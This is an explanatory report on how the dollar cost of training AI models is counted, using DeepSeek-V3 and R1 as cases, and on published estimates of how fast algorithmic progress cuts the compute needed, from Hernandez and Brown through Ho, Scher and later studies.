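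Large companies also save by committing for longer. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared data-centre contracts by their yearly price per megawatt. Contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million, and five-year contracts cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 chips. At that ratio, the short contracts cost about $9.50 per chip-hour and the long ones about $2.30 to $4.50. The comparison is rough because the contracts cover different equipment. Still, a small builder who needs chips for a few weeks can't get the five-year price.

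Choosing a cheaper provider can lower the cost of training. When the median on-demand price of an H100 was $3.92 an hour, one provider, Lium, charged $1.79. At 40% utilisation, that lowers the cost of a 10²¹ FLOP run from about $2,700 to $1,240.

### Counting each saving once

Analysts who multiply the hardware trend by the software trend can easily count the savings from lower-precision arithmetic twice. Suppose a developer halves the cost of a training run by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. An analyst who counts every operation equally sees the same number of FLOP at half the price and attributes the saving to hardware. An analyst who weights operations by their bits sees no change in the price of hardware and attributes the saving to a better training method. Multiplying the first analyst's hardware gain by the second's software gain gives a fourfold saving, although the cost only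 halved.

The opposite mistake is possible too. Epoch AI's 49% trend weights operations by their bits, so it leaves out most of the benefit of moving to a lower precision. Software estimates based on the 6ND rule ignore the number of bits, so they leave it out as well. A calculation that avoids both mistakes treats precision and utilisation separately:

dollar cost = FLOP needed × bits per operation × dollars per peak bit-operation / utilisation

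Byrnes gives a similar example for utilisation. A company buys more chips, and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% on the larger cluster. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. Their work makes the cluster 1.5 times as productive, but an outsider who assumes 60% throughout has already counted that gain as growth in the company's compute.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency includes some double counting of this kind. Amodei gave this figure after saying that an older estimate, 1.68 times a year, left out hardware and more efficient ways of running models. If the fourfold figure already includes cheaper chips, multiplying it by 1.49 to account for them would wrongly raise the total to about 6, and everything other than chips would account for a factor of only 2.7. Byrnes has never trained a language model and presents this as a guess about what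 Amodei meant.

Savings from precision and utilisation are also limited. A developer who starts with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation could gain at most a factor of 4 by moving to 4-bit numbers and a factor of 2.5 by reaching full utilisation. The combined tenfold improvement, which nobody is likely to achieve in full, could happen only once.

### Hardware's share of the fall

Bengio and colleagues report that software progress cuts the FLOP needed by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. If that range is right, chips improving at 49% a year account for 18% to 37% of the total fall in cost, measured on a log scale.

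Byrnes's breakdown of one real case falls within that range. Training a model to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, became about 600 times cheaper in seven years, and Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to hardware, or 28% on a log scale. The factor of 6 comes from assuming that computing power per dollar grows 30% a year, so it isn't an independent measurement. At 49% a year, hardware would account for a factor of 16 and everything else for about 37.

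Hardware may matter more than software for small training runs. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate draws on *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the most important innovations help more in larger runs. If a small builder gained 30% a year from algorithms and 49% from chips, hardware would account for about 60% of the fall in cost. That share would be smaller if the builder also gained from better training data, which Byrnes counts separately, or rented chips, since the rent for an H100 has hardly changed since early 2024.

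## Counting the dollar cost of a training run

Analysts can estimate the cost of a training run by multiplying the chip-hours it used by an hourly rental price. They may instead count the value that the developer's own chips lose during the run, the price of buying the whole cluster, or everything the company spent to develop the model. For the same model, the highest of these figures can be more than 20 times the lowest.

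DeepSeek-V3 illustrates the differences well because DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released it in December 2024, published the chip-hours. It is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

### The rental price

According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which works out to about 57 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million.

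DeepSeek did not pay that amount in rent, since it mostly runs its own data centres. The total also depends on the assumed rental price. It would be $4.7 million at the $1.70 per GPU-hour that one-year H100 contracts cost in October 2025, and $10.9 million at the on-demand median of $3.92 in November 2026.

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are plausible, though some commentators doubted them. By the 6ND rule, V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, or 33% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10% of DeepSeek's number. Its predicted cost was only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed a rent of about $1.16 per chip-hour.

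The $5.6 million covers only the official training run. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and small test runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. Much of the public still took it for the whole cost.

When a developer publishes less, analysts have to guess each input, and the uncertainty multiplies. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low values together gives $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion.

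### What a run costs the owner of the chips

A company that owns its chips still has them after the run, though they are worth less. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charge each run for the value its chips lose while it lasts, plus electricity. This is the amortised cost:

amortised cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32 + energy

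A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value as better ones appear. Because the loss compounds, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. The value per chip includes its share of the server and the network. Cottier and colleagues estimate this value by multiplying the price of a bare chip by 1.64 for the server and by another 1.23 for the network.

DeepSeek hasn't said what it paid for its chips. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.6 billion on servers, or $32,000 per chip. That average includes some weaker chips. An H100 bought at its 2023 price of $30,000 would cost about $60,500 with its server and network. At those two costs per chip, if V3's chips were a year old when training began, they lost between $2.4 million and $4.5 million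 in value during the run. Electricity at 10 cents per chip-hour adds $0.3 million, for an amortised cost of $2.7 million to $4.8 million.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) instead spread the purchase price evenly over two years. At $32,000 per chip, V3's hardware cost would be $5.1 million under that method, rather than $2.4 million.

For the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those based on amortisation, partly because a rental price includes the cloud company's profit. The researchers consider their amortised figures accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs. One of their few checks against a developer's own records used Meta's training log for its OPT-175B model. The log implied a cost of $1.98 million, while their rental method gave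 $1.5 million and their amortised method gave $0.7 million.

AI chips account for 44% of the average amortised cost of a final run. The rest of the server accounts for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%.

### Buying the cluster

The purchase price of the hardware is much higher than the amortised cost because a run uses up only a small part of a chip's life. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, compared with an amortised cost of $40 million. For V3, buying 2,048 chips at $32,000 to $60,500 each would cost $66 million to $124 million.

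A builder that can't rent hardware needs the full purchase price up front. Even with the money, it may not be able to buy the chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on shipping advanced chips to China.

### Everything spent to arrive at the model

Development cost includes experiments, failed runs, staff and data as well as the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated most of this cost for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They assumed that the total computing used to develop a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2. They had little evidence for this range. The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and the group that built the open model BLOOM used about 63% of its computing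 on smaller versions.

Counting the experiments raised the estimated hardware cost of GPT-4 from $40 million to $90 million. To estimate staff costs, Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical one of the 284 listed contributors spent a fifth of their time on the project and earned $330,000 a year, including shares. Across the four models, staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost, hardware 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. If those hardware shares apply to GPT-4, it cost roughly $140 million to $190 million to develop, excluding data purchases and the data-centre building.

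Newer evidence suggests that experiments take a larger share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' yearly spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The spending figures for OpenAI came from press reports, and those for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), came from documents they published before going public.

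| Company | Research computing in one year | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Zhipu | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

All three multiples exceed the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed. But the two methods count different things. A company's yearly total includes synthetic data, models it never releases and research for later models, so some of the spending has little to do with any one release. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the actual FLOP than of the spending.

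If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern as these companies', the research computing behind V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of DeepSeek's junior researchers at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so a year's wages for the whole staff at that rate would add $15 million to $30 million. Senior staff presumably earn more, but some employees would have been working on other projects. The total is about $40 million to $90 million, not counting data.

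| Convention | What it counts | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised | Loss of chip value during the final run, plus energy | $2.7 million to $4.8 million |
| Rental | Chip-hours of the final run at $2 | $5.6 million |
| Purchase | 2,048 chips with their servers | $66 million to $124 million |
| Development | A year's research computing and staff | $40 million to $90 million |

Only the rental figure comes from DeepSeek. The others are rough estimates, and the development cost is the least certain because it is based on other companies' spending patterns.

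Patel and colleagues called the $5.6 million figure wrong and pointed to DeepSeek's $1.6 billion of servers. But the V3 run used about 4% of the chips for two months, so the full price of the servers isn't the cost of V3 either. DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, used the other chips for trading, research and serving customers.

### How fast the cost of the largest runs rises

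The choice of convention affects growth rates much less than it affects the cost of a single run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that amortised costs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, while rental and purchase costs both rose 2.5-fold a year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the study's first version, which covered up to 45 models. A later version covered 41 and found the same amortised rate.

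The choice of models affects the growth rate more. When the researchers left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate, the rate rose to about 3 times a year. Epoch AI's current rate of 3.5 times a year covers only language models since 2020. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they would have reached about $310 million by the time of Grok 4. At 3.5 times a year, they would have reached about $740 million. Grok 4 cost $500 million, which is between the two, so this one case doesn't show which rate is better.

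The cost of the final run can also fall from one model to the next while the total cost of development rises. GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development, including experiments, probably used more. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025.

### The $294,000 model

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it built by training V3 further. An updated version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave the cost of this extra training as $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour.

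| Step | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating worked examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The largest item is R1-Zero, so the total covers more than R1's own final run. It excludes V3, the model that DeepSeek trained further to make both. Adding V3's official run brings the total to $5.87 million, of which the extra training is 5%. Neither total includes staff pay or DeepSeek's experiments testing its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which used older A100 chips.

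Before DeepSeek published these numbers, Patel and colleagues guessed that it was hiding how much computing R1 took because the amount would reveal how many chips it owned. The published run used only 512 chips for about 12 days in total, which doesn't fit that guess unless the omitted experiments were very large.

Other companies' cost figures for reasoning models can also leave out earlier training. MiniMax reported that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $0.53 million. That figure excludes the cost of the model M1 started from and of further pre-training on 7.5 trillion tokens.

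### Why a copy can cost less than the original

The first company to reach a capability level doesn't know which methods will work. It tests many ideas on small models, tries the promising ones at larger sizes and abandons most of them. A later builder can read the published methods, hire people who know the unpublished ones or study how the finished model behaves. Even if it knows only that something is possible, it has a better idea of where to look.

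DeepSeek's V3 uses multi-head latent attention, a design that greatly reduces the memory a model needs when it answers. According to Patel and colleagues, a DeepSeek team took several months to develop it. DeepSeek then published the design, so other developers can use it without paying to develop it themselves.

Researchers can copy a system quickly even with few details about it. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only the outlines of the design. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train. But it scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, so it didn't reach the same capability level.

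If copiers could skip most of the search, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, supports this, but Zhipu's 12.3% offers little support. MiniMax's share also depends on a rough estimate for its video model, Hailuo. Excluding Hailuo's final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, but this understates the true share because the total still includes spending on Hailuo's experiments. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

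Epoch AI concludes from the same figures that MiniMax and Zhipu still have to pay for experiments despite borrowing ideas, since both spend far more on experiments than on final runs. But these companies are trying to build competitive new products, and much of their research goes into things nobody has shown them how to do. A developer only reproducing a two-year-old model from a published method could probably spend a smaller share of its budget on experiments. It would still need some, because published methods omit details and its data and chips would differ from the original developer's.

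### Choosing the right cost

The rental cost of the final run is the best guide to what a builder would pay for one more run if it already had the method, the data, working code and a team that knows how to use them. Such a builder could train V3 for about $6 million, adjusted for changes in rental prices. For a company deciding whether to use its own chips for a run, the relevant figure is the amortised cost, or the rent it could earn by leasing the chips to someone else.

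A new company starting from nothing has to raise enough money to cover development, and usually more, because it must also pay to find and serve customers. Epoch AI has broken down three companies' spending for all or part of 2025.

| Company | Period | Total spending | Research computing | Serving customers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | First nine months | $314 million | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million |
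| Zhipu | First six months | $312 million | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million |
| Anthropic | Full year | $9.7 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Not separated |

Zhipu thus spent more than 50 times V3's final-run cost in half a year. That total gives an idea of what investors in a new AI company must be ready to pay, but it isn't the cost of reproducing one model, because the money went toward building several models and a business.

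Development cost may also fall more slowly than final-run cost, because cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce the cost of a run but not the salaries of the people who prepare it. In the estimate for V3, a year's staff pay is already about three to five times the cost of the final run.

### What happens when the conventions are mixed

Some news coverage of R1 mistakenly compared the $294,000 cost of its extra training with the cost of entire models. CTV News contrasted the figure with a 2023 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost much more than $100 million. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated the figure as refuting Amodei's forecast that a new model could one day cost $100 billion. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* avoided the mistake by adding the roughly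 $6 million for the base model.

Research papers also make vaguer comparisons. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 but doesn't say what the GPT-4 figure includes.

Such mismatches produce wrong halving times. The next table shows how fast training costs would seem to have fallen from GPT-4 to V3 or R1, which appeared 21 and 22 months later.

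| Cost of the older model | Cost of the newer model | Apparent fall | Apparent halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final run, amortised: $40 million | V3's final run, amortised: $2.7 million to $4.8 million | 8 to 15 times | 5.4 to 6.9 months |
| GPT-4's development: $140 million to $190 million | V3's final run, rented: $5.6 million | 25 to 34 times | 4.1 to 4.5 months |
| Altman's figure, taken as $100 million | R1's extra training: $294,000 | 340 times | 2.6 months |

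Only the first row compares like with like. But V3 is a better model than GPT-4, so the row understates how much the cost of matching GPT-4 exactly has fallen. It also excludes the cost of any stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek may have trained on.

The opposite mismatch would make progress disappear. Comparing GPT-4's $40 million with DeepSeek's $1.6 billion of servers would suggest that costs had risen 40-fold.

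Chip-hours allow a cleaner comparison when two developers use similar hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. V3, which equals or beats that model, took 2.788 million H800-hours, about one-eleventh as many. At $2 per chip-hour, the final runs cost $62 million for Llama and $5.6 million for V3. The two models came out within months of each other, so most of that gap reflects different choices by the two developers, and it would also be a mistake to read it as a yearly rate of progress.

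## Estimates from records of past models

Researchers estimate a yearly rate from the trend across many models and several years. Some choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Others fit a formula that relates performance to compute and release date, then calculate the rate from the fitted constants. These methods have produced headline rates of software progress from 1.7 to about 60 times a year.

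### A line through the cheapest models

The line method goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier whose 2012 results set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown retrained popular open-source models on ImageNet and counted the compute each used up to the point where it matched AlexNet's accuracy, meaning that the correct label was among its top five predictions for 79.1% of the images. They calculated this compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it.

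The table shows the models that held the efficiency record. Each number is the model's efficiency divided by AlexNet's, so a number below 1 means the model was less efficient than AlexNet.

| Model | Saving in passes | Saving in compute per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
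| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

By 2019, training a model to match AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute than in 2012. The compute required had halved every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

Seemingly minor choices affect this result. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a 30-fold saving and a halving time of about 18 months. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for reducing the newer models' step size during training, which often made those models look two to four times more efficient but barely changed their final accuracy.

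The choice of task affects the estimate even more. For machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 model needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 model to reach the same performance, so the compute required halved about every six months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* adds that software progress looks slower when the performance threshold is low, because early models could reach it just by using more compute.

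### Adding the date to a scaling law

A formula fitted to many models at once doesn't depend on a single threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu took this approach to ImageNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) and found a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Their result is compatible with Hernandez and Brown's. They suggested that their method also captured improvements in the software libraries that run calculations on chips, which Hernandez and Brown may have missed.

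Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the approach to text. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D. They then assumed that better software has the same effect as a larger model and more data, and that this effect grows by a constant percentage each year. With t for the years since a reference date, the formula becomes

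loss = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

The two new constants, α_year and β_year, describe how quickly the errors from limited model size and limited data shrink when N and D stay the same. The time in which the data requirement halves is

T_D = (β/β_year) × ln 2

and the time for parameters, T_N, follows in the same way from α and α_year. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two savings multiply and their rates add:

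1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the data every 12, for example, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

To fit the constants, Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard test texts, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Only 231 of the models had the loss, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size needed for the fit. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

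The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula. They tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version lets A and B differ between test texts and sets E to zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate E. That version explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' losses.

### Why the interval widened

In the abstracts of both the preprint and the published version, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months. The interval is around 5 to 14 months in the preprint's abstract and around 2 to 22 months in the published version's. The body of each version contains two estimates.

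| Version | Formulas used | Halving time | Interval | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred one | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 95% |
| Preprint | Ten best | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 95% |
| Published | Preferred one | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months | 90% |
| Published | All main forms | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months | 95% in the text, 90% in the abstract |

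Most of the widening comes from a change in what the abstract reports. The preprint's abstract gives an interval that assumes the preferred formula is right, while the published abstract's interval also includes uncertainty about which formula is right. The preprint's estimate from ten formulas already had an interval nearly as wide as the published one. If 90% is the correct label for the published interval, the widening is greater than it seems, because a 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval from the same estimates.

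The original interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a fall by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The new interval of 2 to 22 months corresponds to a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year, though Ho and colleagues say there is reason to doubt the fastest rates.

The interval is wide partly because models grew larger while methods improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. When the researchers removed all Transformers from the data, they estimated a halving time of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that methods were getting worse.

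Extending the trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold saving, but no pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold one. The study also can't separate better algorithms from better training text, and it covers only pre-training.

### Capability scores in place of loss

Post-training and reasoning have changed models a great deal since 2023, and loss on old texts doesn't register most of that change. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a separate study that Anson Ho also led, Ho and colleagues replaced loss with their capability scores, which combine many benchmarks. Their formula is

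C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and the logarithm is natural. The slope k describes how much capability a developer gains from more compute. The constant b describes the quality of the software, so progress appears as a rise in b.

The researchers first estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. They then calculated b for other models and found that, excluding distilled models, it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones.

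If b rises by 0.297, k log F can fall by the same amount without changing C. The logarithm of the compute therefore falls by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, and the compute needed falls by a factor of

exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

a year. Ho and colleagues round this to 6, and it halves the compute needed every 4.7 months. The result depends heavily on which Llama family supplies the slope.

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
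|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 times |

The inputs and results are both rounded, so they don't match exactly, especially in the last row.

A rough calculation shows why a small change in k matters so much. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, and their training compute grew about fivefold. If k is 0.20, the extra compute accounts for 0.32 of that rise (0.20 × ln 5), leaving 0.23 for software. If k is 0.12, it accounts for only 0.19, leaving 0.36. This larger remainder is also divided by a smaller k, so the compute needed for a fixed capability level falls about 20-fold a year instead of about 3-fold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

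Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives a factor of 2.7 to 3.5 a year. This is probably too low, because newer models have more compute and better software, and the fit attributes some of the software's benefit to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gives a factor of 20 a year.

As a check, Ho and colleagues also fitted trend lines to the cheapest models within narrow bands of capability. The median decline in cost was a factor of 10 a year, but the results ranged from 2 to 400. The band from 1.4 to 1.7, which includes GPT-4, gave a factor of 10 a year. Shifting that band down by 0.1 gave a factor of 300.

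This method can produce absurd results when two models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that reduction every month for a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. But the gap came from xAI using more compute than OpenAI to reach a similar level, not from a month of progress.

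### Catching up with the models of 2023 to 2025

Ho and colleagues put their lines in an appendix because they considered them less reliable than their main method. Aaron Scher disagreed in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher argued that the main method had weaker data, since its crucial slope came from only 12 models.

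Scher took training compute from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis, whose index averaged ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, at five-point intervals, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line. At the median threshold, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, halving every three months. An average weighted toward the thresholds with better data gave a 57-fold fall a year, halving every two months.

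| Threshold on the index | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16 times |
| 10 | 3 | 70 times |
| 15 | 6 | 11 times |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6 times |
| 25 | 7 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | 17 times |
| 35 | 5 | 26 times |
| 40 | 6 | 16 times |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 times |

Leaving out the threshold of 45, with the other weights unchanged, lowers the average from 57 to about 25 times a year. The line for that threshold begins with Grok 3 in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Scher acknowledges that developers didn't make a tenfold improvement in that week.

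One reader objected that the whole result came from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The reader argued that their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model of similar quality would look like a great advance. The reader suggested measuring how fast developers catch up with such models separately from how fast they catch up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

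When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. The thresholds of 30, 35 and 40, which involve neither model, had also given rates of 16 to 26. The reader then withdrew the claim that the two models explained the result, but pointed out that removing so little data had changed the average a good deal.

The reply shows that fast catch-up doesn't depend on Grok 3, but the average is still fragile. Many important models are missing from the data because companies keep their compute secret. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Including it would make the line for that threshold start lower and fall less steeply. The data also lack weak models from before GPT-4, which probably makes the lines for the lowest thresholds too steep.

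Scher checked the trend against two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training instead of 8.6 × 10²⁴. This 11-fold reduction is equivalent to about 47-fold a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, so a higher cost of use offset part of the saving in training.

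A rate of 60 times a year can hardly have held for long. Three years at that rate would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 10²⁰, or 67 hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. In early 2026, a run that only matched GPT-2 took 24 chip-hours. Sixty-seven hours is less than three times that, which seems far too little to match GPT-4.

For 2026, Scher expected a rate of 20 times a year, lower than the title suggests, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher also predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold saving. The reader who had raised the objection predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 13-fold, so the two disagreed more about the quality of the evidence than about the likely rate.

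### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better software brings to the most capable models. To measure it, researchers would need to know how well older methods would have worked with today's compute, but almost nobody trains models with old methods and that much compute.

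Developers can catch up faster by learning from the model they are trying to match, including by training on its outputs (distillation), so Scher kept distilled models in the data. Ho and colleagues excluded them from their main estimate, but including them gave a rate of about 5 times a year instead of 6. Distilled models alone therefore don't explain why Scher's rates are so much higher.

Estimates from a larger dataset depend heavily on which developers count as followers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release period and developer. They attributed the remaining variation in scores to the individual models.

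Improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 or 20 months apart, so compute needs fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. Differences between developers were much larger. The most efficient developer, Microsoft, got about 61 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek got about 2.3 times as much. Within the same company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

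The same researchers also tracked the least compute used to train any model that reached a low score on the test, 15% after correcting for guesses. This minimum fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. If those falls took the whole 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, they amount to about 6-fold and 63-fold a year.

One dataset thus produces rates close to both Ho's and Scher's. The statistical model estimates the improvement that developers share, while a line through the models that used the least compute follows the developers who are best at making small models do well on the test. A developer with ordinary skills should expect something closer to the shared rate. That line is also more likely to pick up errors, because a model can easily set a record if its compute has been underestimated.

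Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models to training compute. Ho's 2024 study, which used older data, similarly attributes 60% to 95% of the gains in text prediction to larger models and more data. Fast catch-up therefore doesn't mean that better software accounts for most of the progress in the best models.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of slower progress. The researchers used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. Limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, with errors below 2%, but the limit in mathematics kept rising.

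If methods had become ten times as efficient each year on every kind of task, newer models should have exceeded more of the old limits. The result isn't decisive, because even a large efficiency gain barely raises a score that has nearly levelled off. But it suggests that an average rate can hide the difference between rapid progress in mathematics and little progress elsewhere.

### Unequal skill among developers

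Ho's 2024 formula treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this can distort the result in either direction. If the best developers can lead with modest datasets while weaker developers use huge datasets to make up for poor methods, large datasets will seem to bring little benefit, and the fit will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best developers also have the largest datasets, the fit will underestimate the rate of progress.

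Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations for each of several strengths of this effect, using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho's study. The true rate of progress in the simulations was 45% a year. The standard estimate was 93% when better methods tended to be used with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5), and 16.5% when they tended to be used with larger ones (a correlation of 0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ in skill, which Whitfill had to assume.

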